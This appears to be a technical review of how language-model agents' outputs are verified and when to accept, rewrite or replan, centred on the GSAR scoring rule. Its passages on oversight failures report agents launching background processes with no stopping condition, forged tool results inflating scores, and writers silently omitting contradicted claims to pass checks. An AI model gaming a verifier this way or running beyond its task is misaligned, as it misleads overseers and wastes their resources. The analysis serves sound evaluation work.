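# Accept, regenerate or replan: threshold policies and retry limits for language-model agents whose outputs fail verification

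## What happens after an agent's output is checked

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls tools, such as a web search or a database query, and uses the results to choose its next step and eventually write an output. A verifier checks that output before release. The verifier can be a program test, a trained classifier, or a second language model, which is usually called a judge. Under a threshold policy, the system releases the output if it scores well enough. Otherwise, the system rewrites the output or sends the agent back for more evidence, up to a fixed number of times.

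### An outage investigation

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a team of agents that investigates computer outages. When a monitoring system raises an alert, a coordinating agent draws up a plan and sends out specialists in computing, databases, storage, networks or applications. Each specialist decides what to look at, queries live measurements and logs, reads the results and repeats this until it can hand in a summary. The coordinator then merges the summaries into one report on the cause. The specialists follow the cycle that *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the general pattern of language-model agents: reason, call a tool, observe the result, update the record of what has happened, and repeat until the task is complete or the agent hits a limit.

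Kamelhar's worked example is a report with five claims.

- Processor use on one machine reached 97% at 14:02. A tool reading confirms this.
- The request rate dropped at the same moment. The data show this as well.
- A runaway background job is the likely cause. Nothing the agents gathered supports this; a model inferred it.
- A network fault across the region is also plausible. This is a compatible alternative explanation, and Kamelhar gives such claims partial credit of their own.
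- The overload was brief. A log contradicts this, since the overload lasted through 14:17.

The first two are grounded claims, meaning that the agent has gathered evidence that supports them. All five read equally well, so an on-call engineer, or a repair program that acts on the report automatically, cannot tell the measured claims from the guesses unless something marks the difference.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

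A judge has to trace each claim to its origin. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, instructs judges to find the tool call that would support the claim, confirm that it returned relevant data, and check that the data support it. Judges must also count the sources the agent actually opened, because an agent that read only one source has not cross-checked the claim.

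The simplest verdict is a yes or a no. In *BMW Agents* (2024), a framework for automating tasks with several agents, the verifier returns true or false, and a false sends the whole workflow back to planning. Such a verdict does not separate the outage report, in which three of the five claims hold, from a report in which none do, although the two need different treatment. A verification score preserves this difference by measuring how well the output survives the check, in most of what follows as a number from 0 to 1. Kamelhar computes it as a weighted share of the claims that hold. A threshold then determines which action follows from the score. In *PlanGEN* (2025), a system in which several agents draw up plans, the verifier scores each plan from -100 to 100, and the paper gives 95 or more as an example of a passing score.

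An answer's confidence score can differ from its chance of being correct. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) gives the example of an answer that clears its threshold with a score of 0.75, although comparable answers are correct only about half the time. *AB-RAG* (2026) describes a question-answering system that uses a confidence score to decide whether to keep searching. The paper splits the system's answers at a single threshold and counts how many match the reference answer exactly. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA test, 57.6% of the answers above the threshold matched, and none of the 61 below it did. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 36.5% of the answers above the threshold matched, and none below it did. The score therefore sorted the answers well, but the paper's conclusion that confident answers are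 "usually right" is too strong for HotpotQA, where nearly two thirds of them failed to match, even if exact matching marks some correct answers as wrong because of their wording.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), a study of agents that check and repair their own plans, separates the verifier's signal, which the system can see, from the plan's true validity, which it cannot. A verifier can accept a wrong output, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate, f, is the chance that a wrong output passes. The true acceptance rate, v, is the chance that a correct output passes, so the false rejection rate is 1 − v.

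Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. This table illustrates the effect with invented numbers for 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong.

| Accept at or above | Wrong outputs accepted | False acceptance rate | Correct outputs rejected | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 4 of 70 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 6 of 30 | 20% | 14 of 70 | 20% |
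| 0.95 | 1 of 30 | 3% | 42 of 70 | 60% |

At an acceptance threshold of 0.60, recipients get 81 outputs, 15 of them wrong. At 0.95 they get 29, only one of them wrong, but the system rejects more than half of its correct outputs. No threshold for a given verifier eliminates both the acceptance of wrong outputs and the rejection of correct ones. Reducing both at once requires a verifier that better distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones.

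An evaluation that reports only false acceptances or only false rejections can make a system look better than it is, because a system can eliminate false rejections by accepting everything and false acceptances by rejecting everything. *RCL* (2026), which studies a system that generates code for companies, measures both the share of incorrect programs that the system returns as high-confidence and the share of all programs, including correct ones, that it flags for review.

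The same threshold can also produce very different acceptance rates with different verifiers, so replacing the verifier can change the policy even if the threshold stays the same. Kamelhar instructed a model to write short summaries of the evidence on 200 factual claims and to include at least one confident overstatement in each summary. With an acceptance threshold of 0.80, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted 135 of the 200 summaries when used as the judge, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 24.

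### Three responses and what they cost

Accepting means releasing the output unchanged. It takes no further model calls and no tool runs. (Kamelhar calls this action "proceed".)

Regenerating means rewriting the output from the evidence already collected. For the outage report, a model would receive the old text and the judge's objections, remove or soften the claims about the runaway job and the "brief" overload, and leave the measurements unchanged. According to Kamelhar, this takes one extra model call and no tool runs. The judge must then score the new version, which takes another call.

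Replanning means revising the plan and running tools again. It suits a report whose problem is its evidence, for example because no specialist looked at the background jobs. The coordinator rewrites the plan, sends the relevant specialists out again, waits for their queries and summaries, and assembles a new report for the judge. Kamelhar estimates that this typically costs ten to a hundred times as much as regenerating. No cost measurements support that ratio, and it must vary with the price of the tools. It is hard to dispute that replanning costs more, though, because it includes writing the report again along with a lot of other work. Moving to a more expensive response, whether that is replanning, a stronger model or a person, is called escalation.

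The consequences of rejecting a good report depend on what the agent does next. The rejection may waste one model call, or it may start a second investigation. That investigation may find new evidence, which sometimes corrects an answer, but *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* notes that irrelevant material can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

A policy has to prevent an agent from releasing unsupported outputs, which is the verifier's purpose, and from retrying forever. An agent may run without end if its outputs never pass verification or if it keeps calling more tools. Hou and colleagues call this an infinite agentic loop, a path through the program that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective stopping condition. In one open-source project, they found code that kept calling the model until it returned a response with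 no web search request. The loop had no other way to end, and each round cost more than the last because the code added every exchange to the message history.

Hou and colleagues ran an automatic scanner over the code of 6,549 agent projects. It reported 74 such faults, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is fewer than one project in a hundred, but the count is a minimum, because the scanner detects only loops visible in the source code. It misses agents that keep working without making progress for reasons the code does not show. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds cases from agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. Some got stuck in circular conversations that used up resources. Agents also readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending. The usual guard is a retry budget, a fixed maximum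 number of retries.

### Earlier retry loops

Two papers from 2023 describe methods in which a model checks its result and then either stops or tries again. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, for at most four rounds. The signal to stop could be a numerical score. The method improved results on most of seven tasks, by about 20 percentage points on average, but barely helped with mathematics (0.2 points at best) because the model could not find its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's criticism was that everything looked good. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the agent attempt the whole task again, with written notes on its earlier failures, until an evaluator judged an attempt correct. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. In the question-answering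 tests, the evaluator compared each answer with the known correct one, which a deployed agent does not have, and the agent gave up on a question after three failures in a row. In the terms used above, Self-Refine regenerates and Reflexion comes close to replanning, but neither method chooses between the two.

A year later, *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used two thresholds to make a three-way choice in systems that fetch documents and then answer from them. The check happens once, before the system writes any answer. A small trained model scores each fetched document from -1 to 1 for relevance to the question. If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps the documents and trims them to the useful passages. If all of them fall below the lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web. In every other case it combines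 both sources. Yan and colleagues set the thresholds by trial for each set of questions, choosing 0.59 and -0.99 for questions about little-known subjects and 0.95 and -0.91 for biographies. Removing the middle action lowered accuracy by 0.8 or 0.9 points, depending on the model that wrote the answers, so the third option helped only a little in that setting. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) rebuilt the system and applied the thresholds for little-known subjects to science questions. Of these questions, 88.3% fell into the middle case, so the system rarely chose either of the other two actions.

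### The rule in GSAR

GSAR, short for Grounding-Stratified Adaptive Replanning, applies the three-way choice to the finished output and puts it inside a loop. Its rule has an upper threshold, t_high, and a lower one, t_low, with default values of 0.80 and 0.65:

- accept if the score is 0.80 or more;
- regenerate if it is at least 0.65 but below 0.80;
- replan if it is below 0.65.

The outage report scores about 0.757, which is between the two thresholds, so the system rewrites the report without running new queries. With a single threshold at 0.80, the system would have run the specialists again even though only two sentences needed fixing.

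Kamelhar includes the middle band because many reports fail by overstating evidence that is itself sound. Kamelhar writes that such failures dominate the logs of a production system, but gives no figures. In the test with planted overstatements, between 52 and 84 of the 200 summaries fell into the band, depending on the judge. A policy with one threshold would have replanned all of them. Because a replan costs ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite, the band could save a lot, but the saving shrinks with every rewrite that fails its second check and leads to a replan. Kamelhar offers thresholds of 0.80 and 0.65 as one workable setting and advises each user to adjust them against a small set of human-graded reports.

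## How the verification score is computed and what it misses

The outage report's score of 0.757 begins with a judge that reads the report alongside the raw output of the specialists' tools. In GSAR, the judge separates the report into individual claims and sorts them into four classes:

- grounded (G): the evidence supports the claim;
- ungrounded (U): nothing in the evidence supports it;
- contradicted (X): the evidence conflicts with it;
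- complementary (K): the claim offers a valid alternative view that conflicts with nothing else in the report.

The judge also labels the type of evidence behind each claim, and the label sets the claim's weight. A claim that matches a tool's output weighs 1.00, and a specific figure from the data weighs 0.95. Complementary findings weigh 0.85, claims that rest on something being absent from the evidence weigh 0.70, and inferences weigh 0.60. Kamelhar set these values by judgement instead of fitting them to data, and recommends that each user adjust them. The score is

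S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ·W(X) + W(K))

where W(G) is the total weight of the grounded claims, and likewise for the other classes. The factor ρ (rho) determines how heavily contradicted claims count. Its default is 0.5.

In the outage report, the processor reading and the drop in requests give W(G) = 1.00 + 0.95 = 1.95, and the network fault gives W(K) = 0.85. The runaway job is an ungrounded inference, so W(U) = 0.60. The "brief" overload is a contradicted inference, so W(X) = 0.60, and half of that counts. The result is

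S = (1.95 + 0.85) / (1.95 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.85) = 2.80 / 3.70 ≈ 0.757

The judge also returns its own overall score, but the system bases its decision on the sorted claims so that the same weights apply whichever model does the judging.

### What the formula accepts

The report can pass with one or both of its faulty claims still in it. The table applies the default settings to the same report after a single change.

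| Change to the outage report | Calculation | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80 / 3.70 | 0.76 | regenerate |
| Remove only the runaway job | 2.80 / 3.10 | 0.90 | accept |
| Remove only the "brief" overload | 2.80 / 3.40 | 0.82 | accept |
| Add one more correct tool reading | 3.80 / 4.70 | 0.81 | accept |
| New evidence refutes the runaway job | 2.80 / 3.40 | 0.82 | accept |
| Judge files the network fault as ungrounded | 1.95 / 3.70 | 0.53 | replan |

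Without the runaway job, the report passes easily, yet the engineer still reads that the overload was brief, although a log shows otherwise. S is a weighted average, so enough sound claims outweigh a false one. A report with twenty tool readings and one contradicted inference scores 0.99. A rule that blocks acceptance while any contradicted claim remains would prevent this. One of the simpler baselines in Kamelhar's tests has such a rule, but GSAR does not.

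Stronger evidence against a claim can raise the report's score. Suppose a new log rules out the runaway job. The claim moves from ungrounded to contradicted, its penalty halves, and the report passes at 0.82. Kamelhar restricts ρ to values between 0 and 1, so the penalty for a contradicted claim can equal that for an ungrounded claim of the same type, when ρ is 1, but never exceed it.

The weights have a similar side effect, because a low weight reduces the penalty for an unsupported claim as well as the credit for a supported one. Unsupported guesses usually count as inferences, so their penalty is small. With equal weights for all types of evidence, the outage report would score 3.00 / 4.50 = 0.67, which is lower than its weighted score. Equal weights also lowered the average score of the 200 summaries that contained planted overstatements, by 0.04 to 0.08 depending on the judge. Kamelhar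 counts this in favour of the weights, but a higher score for summaries written to overstate is not an improvement. The paper also suggests that users with strict regulatory requirements reduce the weight of inferences towards zero, to insist on observed facts. In the outage report, a weight of zero would remove the penalty for both faulty claims and raise the score to 1.00.

A report that contains only inferences also scores 1 if the judge considers them all grounded, because the weights in the numerator and denominator cancel. Kamelhar states that replacing a grounded tool reading with a grounded inference strictly lowers the score, but the proof covers only reports that also contain an ungrounded or contradicted claim.

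The score also depends on the number of claims. Adding one more correct tool reading raises the outage report's score to 0.81, even though both faults remain. Splitting the first claim into one for the 97% reading and one for its time would have the same effect if the judge labelled both as tool matches. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium*, a review of how researchers measure the detection of unsupported text, that claim-level results depend on how a method divides the text, and that results from different divisions are not interchangeable.

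The complementary class can decide the outcome by itself. In the example, the network fault earns 0.85 despite having no accompanying evidence, and the system would replan without that credit. Kamelhar tested the class on 200 single claims from FEVER, a public set of factual claims that people have labelled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or undecidable from it. With Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, GSAR accepted 100 of the claims, but only 18 when complementary claims counted as ungrounded. Kamelhar presents this as the strongest argument for the class. However, Opus classified as complementary 44% of the claims that the annotators could not decide, and a lone complementary claim scores 1 and passes. At least part of the gain therefore came from accepting claims that the evidence did not settle. In a later run on 1,000 claims, Opus used the class far less, and the difference shrank to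 about 21 acceptances.

### Omitted claims

A writer can raise the score by silently leaving out contradicted claims, although Kamelhar argues that the penalty for such claims prevents this. The paper's own proof compares a report that keeps its contradicted claims with one that drops them, and the shorter report scores higher. The penalty only ensures that the scoring step counts contradicted claims that are in the report instead of ignoring them. Dropping such a claim is often the right repair, but it becomes a problem when the writer drops the whole subject, so that the engineer never learns that the overload lasted through 14:17.

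To test the penalty, Kamelhar set ρ to zero, and the average score rose under every judge. The score was bound to rise because ρ appears only in the denominator, so the experiment gives no evidence that 0.5 is a good value for ρ.

The formula doesn't measure what a report leaves out. The outage report would score 1.00 if it were cut down to the single processor reading. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured this problem with data from Formula 1 races, where a program can list every fact that mattered to a decision. In Portuguese, 89% of the claims by xAI's grok-4.3 were correct, the highest share among six models, but the model covered only 46% of the relevant facts. In English, it was correct about as often but covered 84%, so a score based only on the stated claims would have missed the difference. When Santillana told five models to state every fact they could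 support, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

An outage investigation has no complete list of relevant facts, so nobody can calculate coverage the same way. GSAR's judge does list gaps it finds in the evidence. The list helps with replanning but does not affect the score.

### Whether the score tracks faithfulness

A score with these weaknesses could still rank real reports sensibly. To check this, Kamelhar had Opus 4.7 grade 50 single claims and 50 of the overstated summaries for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. GSAR had already scored all of them with GPT-5.4 as judge. Kamelhar compared the two sets of scores using rank correlation, which is +1 if both put the items in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

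On single claims, the correlation between GSAR's scores and the grader's grades was +0.53. It fell to +0.25, with a confidence interval that includes zero, under a second version of the grader's instructions written from the viewpoint of a diagnostic engineer. On the summaries, the correlation was −0.24 with one set of instructions and −0.25 with the other, so summaries with higher scores tended, if anything, to get lower grades. The grader agreed with GSAR on whether to accept a summary only about half the time.

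The negative result is statistically weak. Both confidence intervals extend to zero, and 49 of the 50 summaries received a grade of 3 or lower, which leaves little variation to rank them by. But it is the more relevant of the two results, because Kamelhar describes GSAR as designed for summaries that overreach. The paper attributes the mismatch partly to GPT-5.4's tendency to count statements such as "the passages do not mention this" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications. It suggests giving such statements less weight or using a stricter judge. The positive result is also flawed. When grading single claims, the grader saw how GSAR had sorted each one, so its grades were not independent of the scores.

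GSAR also caught fewer contradictions than two existing tools. On 200 FEVER claims, HHEM-2.1-Open, a classifier from the company Vectara, caught every refuted claim, partly because its training data included FEVER. RAGAS, which uses a model to calculate the fraction of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports, caught 63%. GSAR caught 24% with GPT-5.4 as judge and 6% with Opus 4.7. In the run on 1,000 claims, these rates rose to 31% and 37%.

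Kamelhar replies that the benchmark favours binary methods. HHEM and RAGAS get credit for any refuted claim that they score below 0.5, while GSAR gets credit only if the judge labels the claim contradicted, and the judge labels many ungrounded. This objection is fair, because a lone claim with either label scores 0 and leads to a replan. But it does not apply to refuted claims that a judge labels complementary, since these earn credit in the GSAR score, and Opus tended to choose that label in the smaller run. The paper does not report how many refuted claims each method would have released, which would settle the question.

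No human graded any outputs for the comparison with Opus. Kamelhar works at Oracle, and the study used Oracle's database, cloud service and then-unreleased agent software. The paper reports that four runs silently switched from the language-model judge to a simple rule-based one after a change in login status, and that only an audit of the output files revealed it.

### Tests, classifiers and judges

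Other verifiers can supply the score, and they can be compared using their true acceptance rate, v, and false acceptance rate, f. A verifier's discrimination, J, is v − f. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones.

Computer code is usually verified with a set of tests, which are easy to rerun but check only the cases that someone thought to include. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an adversarial auditor to write new tests for patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks. A new test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the reference patch passed. These tests overturned 26.8% of the patches. *UTBoost* (2025) reports a rate of 15.7% for 26 tasks from the same set that had insufficient tests. Debugging tasks leave less room for undetected errors because they start from a nearly correct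 program. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts rejected only 4 of 216 patches that had passed. All three figures give the share of accepted patches that were wrong, which differs from the false acceptance rate because it depends on how often the agent makes mistakes as well as on the tests.

A formal specification, which states mathematically what the code must do, can nearly close the gap. In *SWE-Proof*, the auditor's tests lowered the average pass rate by 0.1 points when agents wrote formal specifications for their own patches, compared with 27.0 points when the specifications were in structured prose.

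An outage report has no test suite, so the verifier is either a small model trained to detect unsupported text or a general model instructed to act as judge. Trained detectors work well on errors that resemble their training data. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The model scored 0.996 on answers that another model had been instructed to make wrong, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two sets of answers with naturally occurring errors. GSAR's overstatements were also planted deliberately, so results on them may not carry over to real reports.

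On Chen and colleagues' own set of natural errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored slightly better as a judge without any training, with an F1 of 0.69. Its results imply that it accepted about 18% of the unfaithful answers and 71% of the faithful ones, which gives a J of about 0.53. Every detector did worse when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters, and logs from an outage can easily be longer than that.

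Comparisons between trained classifiers and general judges depend heavily on the test data. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. The trained classifier MiniCheck ranked second among nine models before they corrected the data and fifth afterwards. On the corrected data, its F1 was 81.2 out of 100, against 86.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Annotators can also miss most of the errors in a text. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second round of annotation on 408 examples from one popular benchmark raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865.

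*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a small model trained on 1,008 scientific claims scored 88.4, compared with 77.9 for GPT-5. However, every model trained on those claims scored a perfect 100 on the category "not enough information", which suggests that the models had learned a quirk of the dataset.

General judges do best when they have explicit criteria or a reference answer. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge with detailed rubrics agreed with humans on 96% of 941 decisions. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a judge matched human annotators on 98.4% of verdicts about whether a claim was faithful, but on only 76% of verdicts about quality. Deployed agents rarely have a reference answer. Without one, the judges in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) levelled off at 77% to 82% on hard tool-calling tasks, and stronger judges did little better than weaker ones.

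Sorting claims into classes, as GSAR requires, can be even harder. *ClaimDB* (2026) tested whether 30 models could tell if a large database supports a claim, contradicts it or contains too little information to decide. More than half of the models scored below 55% accuracy.

A judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that one change of instructions lowered a judge's accuracy by 27.3%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a judge accepts correct proofs and rejects wrong ones, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, which corresponds to a J between 0.53 and 0.75.

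Some judges catch errors mainly by rejecting many outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 86.6% of the bad citations in *HALLMARK* (2026) but also flagged 44.4% of the good ones, which gives a J of 0.42. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, flagged 98.5% of all citations. Its median stated confidence was 0.95, so a threshold on that confidence would not have helped.

Simple agreement rates can make two checks look more consistent than they are. In 77.6% of agent runs in *AgentLTL* (2026), a rule-based check and a language-model judge agreed on whether the answer was grounded. The judge marked 6.4% of answers as grounded and the rule-based check marked 20.9%. Random verdicts at those rates would agree about 75% of the time.

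### Checking the record of tool calls

A judge that sees only the finished text cannot tell whether the agent did the work it describes. In a case from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent reported that an employee had not created a page on a particular date and that a colleague had created the relevant page instead. Two judges who saw only the question and the answer gave scores of 0.90 and 0.85. A program that searched the recorded tool calls for the document the agent needed to open gave 0.273. The gap reflects what the judges could see more than how well they judged.

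Fixed program checks can also reject empty answers, answers of the wrong type, or answers that appear nowhere in the retrieved text. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) combined such checks with a language-model judge in a pilot with five questions. The program checks rejected 24 results, and 8 of those rejections led to a different answer that then passed. The judge, which was the same small model as the agent, rejected 3 results, and 1 of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. These counts do not measure accuracy.

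A program check passes any error that its rule does not cover. One question in the pilot required four linked facts. The agent chose the wrong navigator in the second step and based the third step on that mistake. Both answers had the right type and appeared in the retrieved text, so every check passed.

### Incomplete and forged evidence

All checks against recorded evidence assume that the record is sound. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines a historical archive's research assistant, whose tools worked correctly but described their results badly. One search tool fetched at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)" for a year with 4,772 matches.

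Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on such descriptions, which omitted search limits, the total number of results or the uncertainty of an estimate. Three verifiers judged each answer twice, once with the tool's misleading wording and once with wording that included the missing facts. They accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments with the misleading wording and rejected them in all 90 with the complete wording. Clearer wording barely helped when agents confused document numbers with the numbers of scanned pages.

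The wording of the question also mattered. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written and asked verifiers either whether each answer was supported or whether it was correct.

| Question | Accepted with tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is it correct? | 98% | 0% |

GSAR's judge decides whether the evidence supports a claim. Given the archive tool's output, it could reasonably label "the archive holds 20 documents from that year" as a tool match, with a weight of 1.00.

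Someone who can insert false results into the evidence can exploit the same trust deliberately. A forged tool result can make an unsupported claim count as grounded, with the highest weight, which raises the report's score. Kamelhar acknowledges this risk and suggests checking where tool results come from, but leaves it to future work. The check cannot rely on the text alone, because forged output can look exactly like real output. The system needs its own protected record of which tools ran and what they returned, and should give the highest weight only to results that match it. A match confirms where a result came from and that nobody altered it afterwards, but a genuine tool can still return false data if someone has tampered with the source it reads.

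## Choosing the two thresholds

Whichever verifier supplies the score, someone has to set the thresholds. Kamelhar advises adjusting GSAR's thresholds on human-graded reports but doesn't say what the adjustment should aim for. Pattern recognition researchers have long chosen thresholds that minimize expected loss, and the same calculation works here.

### From costs to thresholds

Let x be the chance that an output is wrong, given its score. Suppose a released error costs 100, while a review by a person costs 10 and catches every error. Releasing the output then costs 100x on average, which is no more than the cost of review when x is at most 0.10.

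A system that can withhold uncertain cases in this way has a reject option. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) credits Chow with the cost-based model. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and how error and rejection rates relate under it.

Three-way decision theory, developed by the computer scientist Yiyu Yao, adds a middle option and derives two thresholds from a table of losses. The table below does this for accepting, regenerating and replanning, using invented numbers. An error has a loss of 100. Regenerating has a loss of 1 and fixes half of the wrong outputs. Replanning has a loss of 15 and leaves a 5% chance of error, which adds an expected loss of 5.

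| Action | Loss if the output is correct | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 100 |
| Regenerate | 1 | 51 |
| Replan | 20 | 20 |

The expected loss is therefore 100x for accepting, 1 + 50x for regenerating, and 20 for replanning. Accepting has the lowest expected loss up to x = 0.02, where 100x equals 1 + 50x. Regenerating has the lowest from there to x = 0.38, where 1 + 50x reaches 20. Above that, the system should replan. Because a high score means a low x, 0.02 corresponds to the upper threshold, t_high, and 0.38 to the lower one, t_low.

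The example so far assumes that rewriting never spoils a correct output. To drop that assumption, let E be the cost of an error, α (alpha) the fix rate and β (beta) the damage rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that a rewrite spoils. Let c be the cost of regenerating, and R the full cost of replanning, including the errors it leaves. The two limits become:

accept up to x = (c + βE) / ((α + β)E)

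replan above x = (R − c − βE) / ((1 − α − β)E)

The formulas hold when α + β is less than 1 and the first limit is lower than the second. Otherwise the middle band is empty.

| Change to the example | Accept | Regenerate | Replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | up to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.38 | above 0.38 |
| Rewriting spoils 5% of correct outputs | up to 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.31 | above 0.31 |
| Rewriting spoils 15% of correct outputs | up to 0.20 | never | above 0.20 |
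| An error costs 1,000 | up to 0.002 | 0.002 to 0.13 | above 0.13 |
| An error costs 10 | up to 0.20 | above 0.20 | never |

A small damage rate has a large effect because most outputs with a low x are correct, so a rewrite has many more chances to do harm than to help. In this example, once rewriting spoils more than about 11% of correct outputs, the middle band disappears and no score justifies regenerating. Anyone who sets thresholds without measuring the damage rate is in effect assuming it is zero.

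The calculation also treats each action as final, whereas GSAR scores a rewritten report again and can still replan it. Suppose the second check caught every remaining error and rewriting introduced no new ones. The expected loss from regenerating would then be 1 + 10x, which is 1 for the rewrite plus 20 for replanning the half of wrong outputs that stay wrong. This is less than the 20 for replanning immediately, even when the output is certain to be wrong, so the system should always try a rewrite first. Replanning immediately makes sense only if the second check misses errors, rewriting introduces new ones, or rewriting almost never fixes low-scoring outputs. The last condition is plausible for reports whose evidence is missing, so the fix rate has to be measured separately for low and middling scores.

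### From a score to a chance of error

Before anyone can estimate x, the chance that an output is wrong, they have to decide what counts as wrong. If one false claim makes a report wrong, x is 1 for the outage report, even though its raw verification score is 0.757. The raw score therefore can't be treated as 1 − x.

Confidence figures from language models are also unsafe to read as probabilities. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested models on extracting names, filling in structured records, answering questions and classifying text. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while average error ranged from 3% on the structured records to 80% on the hardest set of questions. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they were most often wrong.

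Calibration maps scores to observed error rates. The simplest method is to collect a few hundred scored outputs, have people label each one right or wrong, group them by score range, and take the share of wrong outputs in each range as x. Suppose 4% of outputs scoring 0.90 or more turn out to be wrong, 10% of those between 0.80 and 0.90, 25% of those between 0.65 and 0.80, and 60% of those below. In the example with 5% damage, the system should accept up to x = 0.11 and replan above 0.31. With these invented error rates, it would accept scores of 0.80 or more and replan below 0.65, which are GSAR's thresholds. With a different judge, the same limits on x could lead to quite different score thresholds.

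With enough data, a smooth curve can replace the ranges. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) estimated how likely an agent's stored facts were to be wrong, using a statistical model fitted to features such as age and source. It then used held-out data to choose among three calibration curves. This reduced the average gap between predicted and observed error rates from 0.319 to 0.082.

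Strict error limits need large samples. To show with 95% confidence that at most 2% of the outputs above a threshold are wrong, a designer needs about 150 labelled outputs above it with no errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. For outage reports, that could mean different thresholds for network faults and database faults, each of which would need its own labelled sample.

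Calibration also cannot fix a score that ranks outputs badly. GSAR's scores for the overstated summaries correlated slightly negatively with the independent grades. If that result holds up, a calibration curve for such summaries would be nearly flat, and no pair of thresholds would separate the good ones from the bad.

If GSAR's score did equal the chance of being correct, its default thresholds of 0.80 and 0.65 would correspond to x = 0.20 and x = 0.35. Assuming that rewriting fixes half of the wrong outputs and spoils none, these thresholds imply that an error costs only ten times as much as a rewrite, and a replan less than three times as much as a rewrite. Kamelhar estimates that a replan costs at least ten times as much as a rewrite, so the defaults do not fit these assumptions. They would fit if rewriting also spoiled 10% of correct outputs, an error cost as much as 50 rewrites, and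 a replan cost as much as about 10 rewrites and left a 5% chance of error. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for GSAR.

### How badly fixed thresholds transfer

The full results of Kamelhar's test with 200 overstated summaries per judge show how decisions under fixed thresholds vary from judge to judge.

| Judge | Accept | Regenerate | Replan | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 | 0.83 |
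| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 | 0.60 |

At the prices in the worked example, the first round of retries would cost 247 with GPT-5.4 as judge and 1,464 with Opus, almost six times as much. The stricter judges were probably more accurate, because the overstatements were deliberate. All four runs used the same instructions for writing the summaries, but Kamelhar does not say whether every judge saw the same texts, so some of the difference may come from the summaries.

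The four judges agreed much more closely on single claims, each accepting between 26% and 30% in the run on 1,000 of them. A single claim nearly always scores 0 or 1, so the exact position of the thresholds between those values hardly matters. Fixed thresholds cause problems for reports that mix sound and unsound claims.

A threshold that works for one kind of task can also fail on another. In *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) propose a system that sends each step of a task to a small model and escalates to a large one if the small model's confidence is too low. They report that a threshold of 0.93, the default for chatbots, rejected every action that scored between 0.83 and 0.90, although these actions were correct. For agents with stored notes from earlier work, lowering the threshold to 0.85 raised the share of steps that stayed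 on the small model from 14% to 100%.

These scores come from 20 steps of text-based work such as shell commands and incident response, not from agents operating a screen. Much of the improvement also came from the notes. On five questions that required background knowledge, the small model scored 0.82 to 0.84 without notes and 0.95 or 0.96 with them. Either threshold would have rejected all five answers without notes and accepted all five with them.

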